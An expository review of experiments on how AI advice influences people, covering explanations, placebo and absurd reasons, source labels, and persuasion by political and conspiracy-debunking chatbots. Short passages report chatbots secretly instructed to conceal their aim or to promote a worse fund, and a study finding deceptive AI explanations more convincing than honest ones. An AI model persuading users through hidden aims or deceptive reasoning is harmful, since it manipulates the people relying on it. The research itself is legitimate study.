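Reasons did increase the influence of advice in an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024), published in *Conversational User Interfaces*. They gave 472 students ten estimation problems, with advice that GPT-3.5 had generated beforehand. In one problem, described in their 2024 poster on the experiment, students estimated how many football pitches it would take to accommodate all the inhabitants of Germany. Some students saw only the chatbot's number, while others also received an explanation automatically or could press a button to ask for one.

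The study's 472 students gave more weight to advice with an explanation than to a bare number, but it made no detectable difference whether the explanation arrived automatically or the student had asked for it. Rebholz separates these two comparisons more clearly in *The Key Role of Interaction with Algorithms in Augmented Judgment and Decision-Making*, which describes the same students. The study's abstract seems to contradict itself, because it reports that receiving an explanation raised the weight of advice and then that there was no evidence that the weight depended on "whether an explanation was provided or requested".

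Being able to ask for an explanation also raised the weight of advice, and the increase was larger on problems where students asked for one. The difference between problems is weaker evidence because students chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly when they were unsure of their own estimate, and would probably have relied more on the chatbot in those cases anyway.

An explanation can help more with an estimate of this kind than with the footbridge dilemma. Suppose the chatbot answers that Germany's inhabitants would need 12,000 pitches. A student who sees only this number can't tell whether the chatbot calculated or guessed it. If the chatbot adds that it allowed one square metre per person and that a pitch covers about 7,000 square metres, she can check the arithmetic and disagree with an assumption. If she thinks a standing person needs only half a square metre, she should answer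 6,000.

The students did seem to respond to the content of the explanations. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, a later account in In-Mind by the experiment's researchers, reports that the students gave advice less weight when the explanation suggested it might be poor. This is hard to reconcile with pure deference, but it is consistent with either persuasion by reasons or conditional deference.

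*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

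One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's bare answer was one sentence saying no. The explained version added that Brazil has roughly 213 million people and the continent about 440 million, so Brazil's share is about 48%. Readers can follow that division and see that it settles the question, but few know either population, so most would have to trust both figures. They would judge the argument for themselves but defer on its premises, as Marta did when she believed the chatbot about how often old washing machines fail.

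Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar increase when 240 people judged the prices of used cars. An AI system assessed each car from photographs and technical specifications, and some participants also read an explanation in ordinary language. Participants who read the explanation followed the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions became more accurate, but the AI was right 75% of the time, so following it more often could alone explain the improvement.

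An earlier experiment, reported in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), found no reliable effect of adding reasons, even though its questions had right answers. Zhang gave 118 Berkeley students multiple-choice questions from academic tests, with advice from GPT-3.5. Students stated their confidence in each option before and after seeing the advice. The weight of advice was how far they moved toward full confidence in the advised answer, as a share of the distance they could have moved. With a bare answer from a chatbot, the average weight was about 0.33. A written justification added 0.06, with a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.17.

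Zhang's students could also judge the chatbot by its record, because they learned the correct answer after every question. For each ten-point rise in their likely estimate of its accuracy, based on its record so far, they gave its advice about six points more weight. Someone who has seen an adviser get eight out of ten answers right needs its reasons less. Theta's users never learned whether its answers were correct, so the explanation was one of the few signs of quality they had.

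### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Three of the experiments that found no reliable benefit from reasons report enough detail to compare them on a common scale, where 0 means the advice had no influence and 100 means people adopted it completely. The comparison is rough because the first two rows of the table show pass-through and the third shows the weight of advice.

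| Experiment | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT groups | 54 | 43 | −11 (−24 to +2) |
| Choi and colleagues | 32 | 41 | +9 (−4 to +22) |
| Zhang, chatbot adviser | 33 | 39 | +6 (−6 to +17) |

Two of the three estimates suggest a benefit from giving reasons. All three intervals are consistent with an effect close to zero, but also with a moderate benefit for pensions and test questions and none for the footbridge. The recommendation alone, however, had substantial influence in all three experiments. In the pension experiment, even the top of the interval for the rationale's added effect is smaller than the effect of the recommendation alone.

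None of these studies could reliably detect a small effect. If arguments truly widened the footbridge gap by ten points, an experiment with the same number of people in its ChatGPT groups (647) would find a statistically significant benefit only about 30% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit would require about 9,600 people in those groups. Rebholz and colleagues' design was more sensitive because each student made ten numerical estimates instead of one choice. Zhang's students each answered even more questions, but there were only 118 of them, and people vary greatly in how much they trust a chatbot.

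The length of the text could explain some of the positive results. Theta's answer about Brazil had 12 words without the explanation and about 90 with it. Readers who assume longer answers are better would have agreed more often even if they skipped the figures. In a preliminary study of 16 people using ChatGPT, one participant said that the more explanation it gave, the more they would be able to rely on the answer. Rebholz and colleagues also compared an explanation with a bare number, so length could explain part of their result too.

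Length can't explain why reasons failed to help elsewhere. ChatGPT's argument about the footbridge also made the advice longer, and people were no more likely to follow it. If length does make advice more persuasive, the effect of the argument itself must have been even smaller than the measured effect.

A better explanation of the null results is that the reasons gave people little new information. Anyone who reads the footbridge dilemma can see that pushing saves five people and kills one, so an argument based on either fact adds almost nothing. The pension rationale mostly restated a trade-off shown in the table. The explanations for the estimation problems and factual questions, by contrast, supplied figures and steps that participants may not have had. Landes and colleagues, who compared moral advice given with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons, also found that good reasons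 added little.

The kind of question may matter too. When a question has a right answer, an explanation can show how the adviser reached it, and a reader who finds no mistake has grounds for more confidence. In a moral dilemma, a reader may follow every step of an argument for pushing the stranger and still think the wrongness of killing him outweighs it. Zhang found no detectable effect of reasons even on questions with right answers, but students who didn't know the subject may have found his justifications hard to assess. A sensible reader who trusts the adviser may also gain little from a good argument if the recommendation already reflects it.

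An average can also hide the effect of reasons on people who weigh them carefully. Suppose good explanations raise the weight of advice by 0.15 on seven problems out of ten, and poor ones lower it by 0.20 on the other three. The average increase is only 0.045, too small for most of these experiments to detect, even though every explanation changed how people responded. The same could happen with a single dilemma if an argument persuades some readers and puts off others.

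## Experiments that make the reasons worse

Replacing an adviser's argument with a bad one can show whether people had skipped the original or had read it and found nothing wrong, because people who skip the argument won't notice the change. Removing the argument can't show which of these happened.

Landes and colleagues made this replacement in the last of three experiments on everyday moral dilemmas. In the first two, they kept the advice the same and changed what people thought of the adviser, to test whether its influence depended on its reputation.

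### An adviser with a bad record

In the first experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in the UK six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Some people saw only advice for the selfish option and others only advice for the generous one. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a fictitious philosopher with a PhD. After each dilemma, people moved a slider between −50 (selfish) and 50 (generous).

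People who read generous advice answered about 13 points more generously than people who read selfish advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the label had no detectable effect on how far the advice moved them. The sample was too small to rule out such an effect, since the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg provides some support for the lack of a difference, since AI advice and human advice had comparable influence across twenty everyday dilemmas.

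The second experiment tested reputation more directly. Its 490 participants believed they were helping to improve an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI. Each person first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with five other dilemmas. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on one of those five. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give some people useful advice and others advice that only looked useful. When one person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant.

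Everyone then saw their original dilemma again, this time with sensible advice from the first experiment, and answered it a second time. By then they had very different opinions of AdviceAI. On a scale from −50 to 50, people had given the useful version an average rating of 38 and the useless one −33. But the useless version moved them at least as far. The researchers' regression results imply these average shifts towards the advice, in points on the slider:

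| | Generous advice | Selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful adviser | 6 | 18 |
| Useless adviser | 11 | 18 |

Adding across each row shows that the two kinds of advice pushed answers about 24 points apart when the adviser had been useful and 29 points apart when it had been useless. The 95% interval for the difference suggests that a good record could have widened the gap by at most about five points, so this null result is much more informative than the one for the philosopher's name.

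It is still odd that the dancing made no difference. One sensible answer may have undone most of the bad impression, since people's average rating of the useless version rose from −33 to about 1 after they read its advice on the test dilemma. Participants also thought they were testing an unfinished system, so they may have expected its answers to vary in quality and judged each one separately.

The experiment makes it unlikely that people decided whether to defer to the adviser based on its record. They may have found its reasons convincing, or they may have followed the recommendation because the text around it looked sensible. Landes and colleagues designed their third experiment to distinguish between these two explanations.

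### Sentient laptops

This time all 663 participants talked to the useful version of AdviceAI. They answered one of the same two dilemmas before and after reading its advice, which always favoured the selfish option. Only the text supporting the recommendation varied. For the laptop, the three versions were:

| Version | Text supporting the recommendation to sell online | Average shift towards the recommendation |
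|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | $300 is a fair market price, the extra $100 could pay for upgrades or education, and the uncle will probably understand | About 10 points |
| No reasons | A restatement of the dilemma, to match the length of the other versions | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and may feel unappreciated at $200, aliens reward fair laptop sales, and fortune-telling squirrels approve | −7 points |

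People who read the absurd reasons moved away from the advice on average, giving more generous answers than they had before. They ended up about 14 points away from the people who read no reasons, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Landes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between good reasons and none. The figure of 10 points for good reasons follows from the averages they give for those two groups combined, and is about three points more than the bare recommendation moved people. The reported test statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 7 points for this difference, so good reasons may have added nothing or doubled the influence of the recommendation. With this many people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points, nearly the whole effect of the recommendation.

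The researchers conclude that people deferred, but decided whether to do so for each answer separately. They think a reader glances over the advice for obvious faults and follows it if it "seems good enough", which is conditional deference in the terms used earlier. They compare this to how people use code from a chatbot, checking that it doesn't look broken and then running it without knowing whether it will work. They think this may be adequate for code or a routine email but is a poor way to settle a moral question, because the reader learns nothing from it.

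However, participants largely said that AdviceAI had not affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change them. People in all three groups were about equally likely to say they would have answered the same way regardless, but some groups had moved towards the advice and one had moved away from it, so at least some of them must have been wrong.

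People also said that the good reasons made them rethink their answers more than the bare recommendation did. Landes and colleagues treat this as another mismatch between what people report and what influences them. The mismatch may be smaller than it seems, because the good-reasons group did move slightly further, and someone can seriously rethink a question and keep the same answer.

### How well the deference reading holds up

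The experiment addresses several objections to earlier work. Both texts were about equally long, so length can't explain why the bare recommendation did nearly as well as the full argument. Inattention can't explain it either, because people who hadn't read the text would have reacted the same way to the absurd reasons about squirrels as to the sensible arguments. The difference in reactions therefore rules out pure deference, at least as a description of the average participant.

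Persuasion by reasons is harder to rule out. The "no reasons" text recommended selling the laptop "for more money", which is already the main reason to sell it. It then repeated both prices, so anyone could see that selling online was worth another $100. This restatement wasn't entirely neutral either, because it described the uncle's offer as a "financial transaction", which makes a promise to a relative sound like business. The good-reasons version added only some ways to spend the money and a guess about the uncle's feelings. Two groups given nearly the same reason should shift by about the same amount, even if everyone is weighing reasons.

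However, everyone had read about the $200 and the $300 before giving their first answer, and on average they still leaned towards keeping the promise. The main thing they learned before their second answer was that AdviceAI favoured selling online. This counts in favour of deference, although a reminder can also change how heavily someone weighs a fact they already knew.

A second weakness is that nobody answered the dilemma twice without advice in between. People may become a little more selfish on a second look, whatever a chatbot recommends. There is a hint of this in the second experiment, where selfish advice moved people about 18 points and generous advice only about 9, averaged over the useful and useless advisers. If both kinds of advice had an equal effect of about 13 points, a drift of four points towards the selfish answer would produce these figures. With the same drift in the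 third experiment, the recommendation alone would have moved people only about three points, and good reasons would have roughly doubled its effect.

That calculation may be wrong, because people started well towards the generous end of the slider and had less room to move further that way. This could explain the difference without any drift. Including a group that received no advice would have been a simple way to find out whether people drifted. Any drift would have affected every group, so comparisons between them still hold, including the 14-point gap between absurd reasons and no reasons.

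The reversal is less certain than the gap. Landes and colleagues did not predict it, and they advise caution in interpreting it. If the absurd reasons merely cancelled the recommendation, then people would have become 7 points more generous on their second answer without any advice. That seems unlikely, because in the second experiment people became only 6 to 11 points more generous even when the advice urged them to.

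If the reversal is real, one possible explanation is that people generally give negative information more weight than positive, as Landes and colleagues point out. Participants may also have inferred that AdviceAI had no better case for selling online, as people do when an advocate who should have strong arguments offers weak ones. A few may have taken the squirrels for an attention check and moved the slider to show that they were paying attention.

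The choice of dilemmas also limits the conclusions. Only three of the six dilemmas in the first experiment showed a detectable effect of advice attributed to ChatGPT. The researchers dropped one of the three because retesting it would have needed more people than they could afford. Both later experiments therefore used only the two remaining dilemmas, in which advice had already proved unusually influential. Even in these dilemmas the effect was unstable, as the same selfish advice, with its good reasons, moved people about 18 points in the second experiment and about 10 in the third.

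Selfish advice may also be a special case. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the generous advice. A reader who finds the arguments for selfishness poor might still welcome an adviser's permission to take the money. If so, the recommendation itself would matter more, and the arguments less, than they would for advice to keep a promise.

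Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, used a similar three-way comparison for questions of fact. They asked 300 people in the United States to rate how likely ten health statements were to be true. People then saw a verdict from an AI fact-checker, which was wrong half the time, and could change their rating. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw a plausible argument written by ChatGPT. A third group saw the verdict with a poor explanation, which might be about cats when the statement was about people, support the opposite conclusion, or contain nothing definite.

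The bare verdict moved more than half of people towards it. The quality of the explanation also affected how many people moved, but often by less than the verdict did on its own. This fits conditional deference and makes it less likely that the laptop result was peculiar to moral questions or selfish advice. The explanations were also closer to what a poor chatbot might produce than a reason about squirrels is. But most people know much less about medicine than about keeping promises, so they had less knowledge to weigh against the verdict and were less able to spot a bad argument for it.

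Even a plausible reason can reduce agreement when people have opinions of their own. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some of them saw an AI prediction with a "bogus" explanation, which sounded plausible but had little to do with how the system had reached its prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw such an explanation than when they saw none. Participants mostly went with their own intuitions, and an explanation may have given them something to disagree with.

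These results don't show that people would notice bad reasons in general, because absurd reasons are the easiest to catch. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) reports that well-written false reasons can make an AI system more convincing than an honest one. The laptop experiment also had no version with mediocre reasons, so it can't fully separate conditional deference from persuasion by reasons.

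### Reasons with no content

A *placebo reason* has the form of a reason but no relevant content. It lets experimenters test whether people respond to a reason's content or merely to being given one. The idea comes from a photocopying study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*.

An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or a placebo, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants a copier. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people who agreed:

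| | No reason | Placebo reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

Langer and colleagues argued that people handle small favours by habit. They hear a request followed by a reason and agree without taking in what the reason is. A larger favour makes them think, so an empty reason doesn't help.

Popular accounts usually leave out the large favour and present "because" as a word that makes people comply. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, traces this version through a recent business book and news coverage of it. He also argues that the data are too noisy to support even the original claim. The placebo's effect on small favours is a difference of five people, or 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The contrast between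 small and large favours has a standard error of 19. Results this uncertain often fail to replicate.

Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), did not reproduce the original result. People at the copier were less willing to let someone go first who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick". They seem to have been listening to the reason, and a poor one counted against the person who gave it. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is probably true but is a much weaker claim than the one that became famous.

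Agreeing to a request is also different from taking advice, since someone can let a stranger use the copier without changing their mind about anything. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea in a setting closer to AI advice, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people in Germany, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

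One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebo explanations, such as a statement that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. A third saw real explanations, which included how certain the app was and that it had worked out calories and nutritional values from the mother's details. Afterwards, 2 of the 10 people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of 10 who saw placebos and all 10 who saw real explanations. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did.

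With ten people in each group, a split of four to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and Eiband and colleagues present their results as a reason for larger studies. The placebo also promised that the salad would produce the best result, and people who saw no explanation don't seem to have received that promise. Three of those who read the placebo and still rejected the salad mentioned this promise. The app may have influenced people by recommending the salad more strongly, whether or not they took the rest of the sentence for a reason.

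Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several of them. In one study, placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they raised trust only when readers thought a human had written them. In a third, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that no kind of explanation, real or random, raised the trust people reported, and that adding explanations to the most accurate system lowered it. People may have lost confidence in that system, which was nearly always right, once they saw that its explanations didn't resemble human reasoning.

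In the laptop experiment, the group with "no reasons" may also have received a placebo, because a hurried reader could easily have mistaken the restatement of the dilemma for an argument. If so, good reasons and placebo reasons worked about equally well, and a bare recommendation might have influenced people less. The footbridge experiment makes this less of a worry, because one sentence of advice was enough to influence people.

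### Sharing someone's reasons but not their decision

The same reason can also be bad from one person's point of view and good from another's. Someone who cares mainly about friendship may find an argument about career prospects irrelevant, even when it supports what she wants to do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people prefer an adviser who shares their decision or one who shares their reasons.

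They asked 121 people in the United States and the UK to complete a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, a close friend called Maya is having her 30th birthday party, but the user is exhausted and has a work presentation on Monday. If someone's answers put loyalty to friends above personal success, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that person's values favoured. Three AI advisers then replied:

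| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go | Being there shows Maya that you care |
| Shares decision only | Go | Handling a full schedule shows discipline and builds your reputation |
| Shares reasons only | Stay home | You would be too worn out to be good company, and Maya deserves your real attention |

People read all three replies side by side, then chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that shared only reasons in 40% of cases, the one that shared both reasons and a decision in 31%, and the one that shared only a decision in 29%. The first adviser's lead over each of the other two was statistically significant.

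The figures don't really support the conclusion that people care more about reasons than about recommendations. The advisers with 31% and 29% gave the same recommendation for different reasons, and people showed no clear preference between them. The most popular adviser stood out because it recommended the other option. Park and colleagues suggest that people wanted to hear an alternative argued from values they hold.

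Another possible explanation is that many people may simply have preferred the option their scores counted against, since a questionnaire about values predicts particular decisions imperfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. Only one of the three advisers recommended that option. If people followed their higher-scoring value in 60% of cases, always chose an adviser who agreed with them, and picked at random when two did, that adviser would be chosen 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. This is almost exactly what happened, and it would not require reasons to have played any part. A fourth adviser who shared neither the person's decision nor their reasons would have helped to separate these explanations. Park and colleagues had prepared suitable replies but showed each person only three.

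The differences between the reasons may also have been too subtle. In a check before the main study, readers compared pairs of replies that made the same recommendation for different reasons. On a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons), they rated the pairs 3.02 on average. If participants found the reasons about as hard to tell apart, they could hardly have used them to choose between advisers.

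The preference also faded when people considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, where no adviser had a reliable lead. People declined to use any of them in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. But they had to decide without seeing what the advisers would do, so the change may reflect missing information as much as the greater responsibility.

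Choosing an adviser is different from being influenced by one. Park and colleagues never asked people what they would do about Maya's party, before or after the advice, so the 40% isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. A person might consult the dissenting adviser to hear the best case against her plan and still go to the party. Conversely, in the second AdviceAI experiment, people who had seen the useless version moved just as far towards its advice as everyone else, but then said they were less willing to follow it.

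## Experiments that change the adviser's name or the facts in its argument

People who had seen AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance thought badly of it, but its next piece of advice influenced them just as much. Experimenters find a similar gap between opinion and influence when they change only the adviser's name. If people defer to advisers they trust, the same advice should influence them less under a name they trust less.

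### Identical advice under different names

In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) gave 196 people two legal dilemmas: whether to grant a prisoner parole and whether to accept an insanity plea. People rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it, and rated it again. Some read that the argument came from a "legal advisor" and others that it came from an "AI legal advisor".

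Opposing arguments pushed ratings about 14 points apart in the parole case and 16 points apart in the insanity case. Aydin and Malle detected no difference between the AI's influence and the human's, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 7 points for parole and 9 for the insanity plea, so the AI label could have halved the influence of the advice without the researchers detecting it. People approved of the AI less than the human, by 8 points in one case and 10 in the other, but those who approved more of their adviser didn't move further towards its advice.

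In a second experiment, 211 people each read one case and heard from both advisers, who argued opposite sides. The two advisers again had similar influence, even though the direct comparison could have led people to side with the human. Approval of the human was higher than approval of the AI, by 12 points in the parole case and 23 points in the insanity case.

Aydin and Malle conclude that people assess the content of advice separately from its source. But judging by the study's trust ratings, people could also have deferred to both advisers. They rated the human much higher than the AI on moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity (3.48 against 2.54), but only slightly higher on performance trust, which covers competence and reliability (3.47 against 3.14). Someone who defers mainly needs an adviser who is likely to be right, and people thought the two advisers were nearly equal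 in that respect.

Kappes and colleagues (2026), at City St George's, University of London, found the same gap when people could win or lose real money. Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the experiments. Most of the more than 1,250 participants said they would rather have advice from a human than an AI. They then made investment decisions, received advice from a randomly assigned adviser, and could revise their choices. Both kinds of adviser influenced them equally. The news report gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large a difference the experiments could have missed.

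The evidence is more precise for political messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers attributed them to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody. On average, the messages raised support by about 10 points. They raised it by 1 point less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. At the low end of that interval, the AI label would have reduced a message's effect by about 30%.

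*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that reached a similar conclusion from 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do.

Labels affect how people rate advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), AI-written advice received better ratings under an expert's name than under no name. Readers in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) trusted comments more when they were labeled as human-written rather than AI-written. But judging an argument to be persuasive is different from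 being persuaded by it, so studies that measure only ratings may exaggerate how much a label protects people from an AI's influence.

### Why the label can fail even if people defer

Finding that the adviser's identity makes no difference doesn't show that its reasons persuaded people, because they may defer equally to any adviser. Suppose readers have no view about paying student athletes, and think a human expert is right about such questions 72% of the time and an expert AI model 70% of the time. If they defer completely, they will end up 72% confident in the human's recommendation and 70% confident in the AI's. An experiment as precise as Gallegos and colleagues' would miss a two-point difference about four times in ten. Gallegos and colleagues also described both the human and the AI as experts, so any difference was likely to be small.

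People may not use the adviser's name to decide when to defer. If they accept any single answer that looks good enough, as Landes and colleagues suggest, changing the name will have little effect even though they are relying on the recommendation.

A label can also fail because people already know the information in it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the notice gave them almost no new information.

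Changing the adviser's name is more informative when experimenters also vary whether the advice includes reasons. If a trusted name made a bare recommendation more influential but made no difference to a full argument, that would suggest that people given the argument were weighing it rather than relying on the name. Petty and colleagues found something similar among students who might have to sit the new exam. These students' attitudes depended on the quality of the arguments and hardly at all on the source.

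### Telling people about the adviser's motives

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a different warning. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth, and ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This reduced the change in their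 beliefs by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%).

So people seem to care less about whether an adviser is a machine than about whether it has a motive to mislead them. Someone who weighs reasons would also care about motive, because they depend on the adviser for facts, and an adviser with a motive to mislead may choose those facts selectively. Their concern about motive therefore doesn't show that people would otherwise have deferred to the recommendation. In both experiments, people who received the warnings argued back more. Suspicion seems to have made them resist the arguments more actively, which fits persuasion by reasons at least as well as it fits deference.

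Disclosing an adviser's motive doesn't always weaken its influence. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two index funds, one of which was always worse for the amount they had decided to invest. A chatbot raised the share who chose the better fund by 24 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was no weaker when people learned that it belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice. The funds' fees were hard to compare, so people may have had no judgement of their own to rely on. The disclosure was also less explicit than the chatbot's actual instructions to promote one fund.

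### Political chatbots with and without facts

Two large studies published in December 2025 found that what a political chatbot said clearly affected how much it changed people's views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, using 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions.

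Talking to a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, compared with having no persuasive conversation. The shift was 10.6 points when the model was told to provide facts and evidence. Models were less persuasive than with the simple instruction when told to use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and exchanges personal stories. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

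Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) went further in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, by instructing some chatbots to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, each chatbot argued for one of two leading candidates. People marked their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far apart opposing chatbots pushed people's preferences.

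| | Standard chatbot | Chatbot without facts | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1,530 people | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) |
| Poland, 2,118 people | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |

The chatbots without facts still supported a candidate and could still appeal to feelings, but they lost more than half of their influence in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland. If people were only deferring to the chatbots, removing the facts would not have caused this loss. The Polish experiment also had a version that used facts but didn't tailor its arguments to the person, and its influence was not detectably lower than the standard chatbot's.

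After a chatbot argued for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki without using facts, his own supporters moved about 3 points towards his rival. This resembles the maths teacher's faint praise, which lowered students' opinion of James. However, people who start near one end of a scale tend to move back towards the middle, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the movement.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI by about 14. The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against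 it. Readers' ratings suggest that information mattered most, although shorter messages differ in more than the number of claims. The limit lowered readers' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how well the AI understood them by 7.

All these results concern opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that instructing the AI to provide information about an issue was among the most effective ways to change people's attitudes but the least effective way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition. Facts that change someone's opinion may therefore do little to make them follow advice about what to do.

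### Removing the facts from arguments about conspiracies

Costello, Pennycook and Rand first reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect persisted two months later. Believers describe a theory and their evidence for it, and the AI responds to that evidence. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the American flag seemed to wave may learn that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge.

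The AI might have worked because it gave people good counter-evidence, because they saw it as a neutral authority, or because it was patient and friendly. To test these explanations, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4. Their average rating before the conversation was about 82.

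| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| People know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| AI avoids evidence and reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence was reliably less effective than the standard one. In that version, the AI still said that the theory was false, so people received a recommendation about what to believe. Even the 3.8-point fall in their confidence may overstate the AI's effect, because in a second experiment, people who discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, also became 1.4 points less confident in their theory. Subtracting this leaves a fall of only two or three points for the AI's verdict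 and its non-factual appeals combined.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing reasons, because the AI replaced them with other material. In 91% of conversations without evidence, its first message acknowledged the believer's feelings or asked the believer to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It also told more stories and used more analogies. Some believers may have found this irritating or manipulative, in which case the experiment partly measured the effect of bad reasons. Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of facts from that of the citations and precision that came with them.

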